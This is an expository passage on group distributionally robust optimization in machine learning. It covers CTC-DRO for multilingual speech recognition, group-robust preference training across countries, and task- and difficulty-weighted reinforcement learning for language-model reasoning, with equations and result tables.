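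Oren and colleagues' result shows that group DRO can help without a spurious feature when the model has to trade off accuracy on one group against accuracy on another. Their models processed single sentences, whose source is often unclear at the start. The DoReMi proxies processed up to 1,024 tokens at a time, and a few sentences are usually enough to tell whether a text is an email, a patent or computer code. This makes the trade-off between domains much smaller, which may be why group DRO helped the proxies themselves so little.

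## Fine-tuning large speech and language models with group DRO

Group DRO can help large pre-trained speech and language models, but the original version often makes them worse. Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025) show this in *CTC-DRO*, a study of models that transcribe several languages. The original version raised the worst language's error rate in seven of their 14 settings and the average error rate in all 14. A modified version lowered the worst language's error rate in all 14. The original fails because the languages' losses are not comparable. Similar problems arise when group DRO trains language models on human preferences or reasoning tasks.

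### Why one language has a higher loss than another

Bartelds and colleagues fine-tuned each model on six languages at a time, with every language as a group. The network divides a recording into short frames and gives each frame a probability for every character and for a blank symbol. An alignment picks one symbol per frame, and merging repeats and dropping blanks turns it into a transcript, so "c, c, a, blank, t" becomes "cat". The loss function, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), adds up the probabilities of all alignments $Z$ that produce the correct transcript:

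$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CTC}} = -\log \sum_{Z} \prod_{d=1}^{D} p(z_d \mid X)$$

Here $X$ is the recording and $D$ is the number of frames. An alignment's probability is a product over all frames, so longer recordings usually have higher losses. Suppose one alignment dominates the sum and the network gives each of its symbols a probability of 0.9. The loss is then 10.5 for a recording of 100 frames and 21.1 for one of 200 frames, although the network predicts each frame equally well in both.

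Group DRO treats the longer recording as twice as hard. In one of the study's language sets, Spanish recordings average 11.1 seconds and German ones 4.8. Bartelds and colleagues found that group DRO gave Spanish extra weight even though it was among the languages the models transcribed best.

Dividing the loss by the length of the recording or transcript did not solve the problem, because languages also differ in their sounds and recording conditions, and therefore in their lowest achievable loss. Piratla and colleagues saw group DRO concentrate on a noisy group for the same reason. To account for such differences, Oren and colleagues subtracted the loss of a simple baseline model, and DoReMi later did the same with a reference model, but Bartelds and colleagues know of no reliable equivalent for speech.

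### The modified weight update

CTC-DRO first makes the batches comparable. Each batch contains about 50 seconds of audio from a single language, and the algorithm uses the sum of the losses in the batch instead of their mean. If Spanish and German both had a loss of 3 per second of audio, the mean would be about 33 for Spanish and 14 for German, but both sums would be 150.

It then changes how the group weights grow, by dividing each group's loss $L_g$ by its current weight $q_g$ plus a constant $\alpha$ (the step size is $\eta$):

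$$\text{group DRO: } q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_j q_j\, e^{\eta L_j}} \qquad\quad \text{CTC-DRO: } q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta L_g/(q_g+\alpha)}}{\sum_j q_j\, e^{\eta L_j/(q_j+\alpha)}}$$

Suppose two languages have constant losses of 2 and 1 and equal starting weights, with $\eta = \alpha = 0.1$. In the first update, group DRO multiplies the weights by $e^{0.2}$ and $e^{0.1}$. CTC-DRO multiplies them by $e^{0.2/0.6}$ and $e^{0.1/0.6}$, which shifts them slightly more, but the main difference between the methods appears in later updates.

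| Updates | Weight of the high-loss language, group DRO | Weight of the high-loss language, CTC-DRO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.525 | 0.542 |
| 10 | 0.731 | 0.679 |
| 100 | 0.99995 | 0.700 |

Group DRO eventually gives the second language almost no weight. CTC-DRO settles at weights of 0.7 and 0.3, because $L_g/(q_g+\alpha)$ is then 2.5 for both languages and the weights stop changing. From weights of 0.9 and 0.1, a group DRO update would raise the larger weight to 0.909, while a CTC-DRO update would lower it to 0.870.

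A larger $\alpha$ brings the method closer to ordinary group DRO. For $m$ groups with constant losses, the resting point is

$$q_g = \frac{L_g\,(1+m\alpha)}{\sum_j L_j} - \alpha$$

as long as this is positive for every group. With six languages and $\alpha = 0.1$, a language loses all its weight only if its loss stays below three eighths of the average. With $\alpha = 1$, the largest value in the study, the threshold is six sevenths of the average, so even a slightly easier language could lose its weight in a long enough run.

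### Results in five sets of languages

Both models were pre-trained on unlabelled speech, XLS-R on about 436,000 hours in 128 languages and MMS on about 491,000 hours in 1,406 languages. Bartelds and colleagues added two layers and an output layer to each model and fine-tuned the whole network. For each language set, they chose two languages with low error rates in earlier work, two with high error rates and two in between. Each language had one hour of training data and ten minutes of test data.

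The character error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra characters divided by the length of the correct transcript. It can exceed 100% if a model adds many characters. In the XLS-R results below, ERM was trained on the same length-matched batches as CTC-DRO.

| Languages | Worst language: ERM | Worst language: group DRO | Worst language: CTC-DRO | Average: ERM | Average: group DRO | Average: CTC-DRO |
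|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech, Mandarin, Min Nan, Polish, Romanian, Spanish | 64.9% | 78.4% | 57.6% | 25.2% | 30.0% | 22.5% |
| Cantonese, Croatian, English, Italian, Persian, Slovak | 68.8% | 58.8% | 45.0% | 19.0% | 21.6% | 15.8% |
| Khmer, Korean, Northern Kurdish, Nynorsk, Southern Ndebele, Tatar | 33.2% | 38.0% | 32.2% | 17.0% | 25.1% | 17.7% |
| Sindhi, Slovenian, Southern Sotho, Spanish, Urdu, Western Mari | 29.7% | 25.6% | 24.2% | 14.6% | 18.6% | 13.7% |
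| English, German, Hebrew, Japanese, Russian, Spanish | 114.8% | 92.9% | 71.5% | 29.9% | 36.8% | 23.8% |

With MMS, the worst language's error rate averaged 51.7% over the five sets under ERM, 52.0% under group DRO and 41.7% under CTC-DRO.

CTC-DRO usually lowered the average error too, but most of that improvement came from the worst language. In the set with Japanese, XLS-R's error on Japanese fell by 43.3 points, while its mean error on the other five languages rose from 12.9% to 14.3%. In the set with Cantonese, the mean for the other five rose from 9.0% to 10.0%. CTC-DRO therefore still makes the usual trade-off between groups, but the losses are small. Under ordinary group DRO, the five languages other than Japanese had a mean error of 25.6%, about twice as high as under ERM.

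The group weights explain that damage. In the Japanese set, ordinary group DRO put nearly all the weight on one language for long stretches of training. CTC-DRO spread the weight more evenly and kept Japanese as one of the two most heavily weighted languages. Its weights fell below 0.1 only for German and English, which both had low error rates.

Some of CTC-DRO's advantage over ERM comes from model selection. Bartelds and colleagues kept the ERM checkpoint with the lowest development loss, but for both DRO methods they kept the checkpoint that most improved the worst language on development data. They also tried six combinations of step size and $\alpha$ for CTC-DRO but only two step sizes for group DRO. Selection is unlikely to explain gains of 20 to 40 points, but it could explain the one-point gain in the set with Khmer. In repeated runs on the two sets with the smallest gains, the larger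 improvements were stable across random seeds.

Removing either part of CTC-DRO greatly raised the worst language's error rate. With MMS on the Japanese set, that rate was 57.5% for the full method, 84.6% without length matching and 102.1% without the new weight update. The last figure is much worse than ordinary group DRO's 62.2%, possibly because this version still summed losses over each batch. A sum is several times larger than a mean, so the weights would have moved faster and collapsed sooner.

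The methods differed more when training used all the available data, which included far more for some languages than others. XLS-R's error on Cantonese was then 97.2% with ERM, 102.9% with group DRO and 51.4% with CTC-DRO. With 18 languages and equal amounts of data for each, CTC-DRO reduced the worst language's error by about 9% relative to ERM for both models.

None of these models started from random weights, but comparing XLS-R with MMS partly tests whether broader pre-training shrinks the gain. The two models have the same architecture and training objective, but MMS covers eleven times as many languages. CTC-DRO reduced the worst language's error by an average of 16.2 points with XLS-R (26% of ERM's error) and 10.0 points with MMS (19%). This fits the claim that the gain shrinks, but nearly all of the difference comes from the sets with Cantonese and Japanese.

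Group DRO is also used for other speech tasks. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey, lists CTC-DRO alongside a method that applies DRO to speech emotion recognition. *Towards Fair ASR For Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning* (2025) uses a corpus with 26 varieties of English. It weights ERM and group DRO equally and adds two smaller terms.

### Countries as groups in preference training

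After pre-training, developers often train a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which people preferred. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred answer $y_w$ relative to the rejected answer $y_l$, compared with a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta h), \qquad h = \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

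The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, and $\beta$ sets how far the model may move from the reference. A related method, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces this loss with $(h - 1/(2\beta))^2$, which discourages overconfidence.

Averaging the loss over everyone favours the majority's preferences. In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) therefore minimised the loss of the worst-off group. Their algorithm adjusts the group weights as group DRO does and corrects for group size. It also adds the group to the prompt, so the model can give different answers to different groups.

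The main experiment used Gemma-2B, a small pre-trained language model, and survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 questions per country. The preferred answer was the most popular option in that country, and the rejected answer was another option chosen at random. Averaged over five runs, group-robust IPO had a lower worst-country loss and a higher worst-country accuracy than ordinary IPO, because it gave more weight to the two countries on which the model was weakest before preference training.

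Always treating the most popular option as the winner also avoids a problem with comparing losses between groups. If the labels came from individual people, a group whose members split 60 to 40 on every question would have a DPO loss of at least 0.67, while a group that split 95 to 5 could reach 0.20. Group DRO would give extra weight to the divided group even if the model predicted its preferences perfectly.

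According to Ramesh and colleagues, the method has no significant advantage when the groups are equal in size and difficulty. Their synthetic tests support this. When two groups differed only in size, weighting the examples by group size performed almost as well as the robust method. When the groups were equally large but differed in difficulty, only the robust method improved the worst group.

Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, later found almost no gain. They trained two small language models on preferences derived from a dataset of emotional texts and automatically clustered the examples into six groups. One of their comparison methods changes only the group weights and includes the 2024 method as a special case. The table gives the comparison method's worst-group accuracy in choosing the preferred answer.

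| Test data | Qwen2.5-0.5B: DPO | Qwen2.5-0.5B: group weights | LLaMA-3.2-1B: DPO | LLaMA-3.2-1B: group weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 77.8% | 77.3% | 86.2% | 87.0% |
| Different group proportions | 76.2% | 76.8% | 83.4% | 83.4% |
| Reworded prompts | 77.0% | 78.3% | 85.4% | 85.9% |
| Different preferences | 78.2% | 79.2% | 81.4% | 81.2% |
| All three changes | 76.4% | 76.1% | 82.6% | 82.9% |

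The mean gain across the ten comparisons is 0.35 points. Clustering by similarity does not isolate people for whom the model performs poorly, so the groups may have been too alike in difficulty for weighting to matter. On the Qwen model, Jian and Yang's full method raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 5.2 points over DPO, while a version that only perturbs the prompts during training gained 4.5 points.

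### Tasks as groups in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning improves a language model's reasoning by having it answer questions and rewarding the correct answers. The most common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which a "group" is several answers to the same question. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one answer in four is correct and earns a reward of 1, while the others earn 0, the correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely.

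Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task GRPO*, applied the idea behind group DRO to this setting, with whole tasks as the groups. They base the task weights on average rewards instead of the loss, because a task that the model has mastered can have the same GRPO loss as one on which it always fails. When the answers to a question are all right or all wrong, their advantages are zero. Even in the example with one correct answer, the advantages add up to zero.

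Strict worst-task training still failed in a familiar way, as nearly all the weight moved to whichever task was currently worst. To prevent this, the method combines a task's average reward $J_k$ with its latest improvement $I_k$:

$$\xi_k \leftarrow \xi_k - \beta z_k\Big(s_k - \sum_j z_j s_j\Big), \qquad s_k = I_k + \lambda J_k$$

Here $\beta$ is a step size and the task weights $z_k$ are proportional to $e^{\xi_k}$. A task gains weight if its combined score $s_k$ is below the weighted average. A large $\lambda$ puts more weight on the task with the lowest reward, while a small one puts more weight on tasks that are improving slowly.

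Questions with zero advantages also distort the weights, because the model learns nothing from them. Suppose training draws 100 questions from each of two tasks, and 80 from the first and 20 from the second have zero advantages. The first task then supplies only 20 of the 100 useful questions. The method corrects this by drawing more questions from tasks where many have zero advantages. In this example, it would draw four times as many from the first task as from the second.

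The main experiments used Qwen2.5-3B and three kinds of puzzle: reaching a target number by arithmetic (Countdown), working out who owns what from written clues (Zebra), and finding the rule behind a transformation (ARC). The baselines included GRPO and DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards questions with zero advantages and draws new ones. Both sampled the tasks equally.

With the easy, medium and hard versions of three puzzles treated as nine separate tasks, the new method reached 46.3% accuracy on the worst task, 16 points higher than GRPO and 6 points higher than DAPO. This result used the setting that most favoured the worst task, and average accuracy fell as $\lambda$ increased. With only the medium versions of the three puzzles, the method beat every baseline by at least 6 points on the worst task without lowering average accuracy.

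The gain persisted when Ramesh and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, on mathematics, ARC puzzles and science questions. On ARC, the worst task, DAPO reached 25.0% accuracy and the new method scored 12.6 points higher. It matched DAPO's final result after 5.5 hours of training, while DAPO took 13.3 hours.

### Difficulty levels as groups

*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) groups mathematics questions by how often the model has recently solved them. Questions change groups as the model improves, whereas other work on group DRO fixes the groups in advance. One version of the method gives some groups more weight in training. Another keeps the weights equal but samples more answers for some groups, with the same average number per question as GRPO.

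The table shows how often at least one of eight answers was correct, averaged over benchmarks, for three sizes of the pre-trained model Qwen3.

| Parameters | GRPO | Adjusted weights | Adjusted number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.7% | 55.7% | 56.1% |
| 4 billion | 56.3% | 63.7% | 62.3% |
| 8 billion | 62.0% | 67.6% | 67.8% |

These gains are in overall performance, measured at each run's best checkpoint. In a smaller test on the MATH benchmark, worst-group accuracy was 33.9% for GRPO, 37.7% for a version of group DRO with groups based on question classes, and 39.6% for the new weighting method. The simpler question-class version achieved 3.8 points of the new method's 5.7-point gain over GRPO.

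It is less clear that the method concentrates on the model's worst failures. It sets the weights by the GRPO loss, which Ramesh and colleagues consider unreliable for comparing groups. The study groups questions by how often the model recently solved them when given eight attempts, and most of the extra weight went to those solved 60% to 90% of the time. Training on questions the model can solve, but not reliably, may well be efficient, but it differs from minimising the worst group's loss.

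### Unequal difficulty instead of a misleading feature

These gains came from giving more training to groups that were harder to learn. On Waterbirds, where the background misleads the network, most of the gain that Sagawa and colleagues measured came from sampling all groups equally. The groups here were already balanced, since every language in the main speech experiments had an hour of training data and the baselines in *Multi-Task GRPO* sampled the tasks equally. The closest parallel in the earlier benchmarks is MultiNLI, where group size was also a poor guide to difficulty and adaptive weights did much better than equal ones.

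A speech model has to recognise the language to transcribe it, whereas a bird classifier does better if it ignores the background. Under ERM, the models in the main speech experiments identified the language correctly in 88% to 99% of recordings, so confusion between languages can't explain most of their errors. None of the speech or language-model studies tested whether retraining the last layer would be enough, as it was on Waterbirds. A model that gets most Japanese characters wrong may well need better features too.

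Pre-training can also create the gap between groups that group DRO later narrows. In the survey experiment, Gemma-2B was weaker on two countries before preference training began, and Ramesh and colleagues traced this to the base model.
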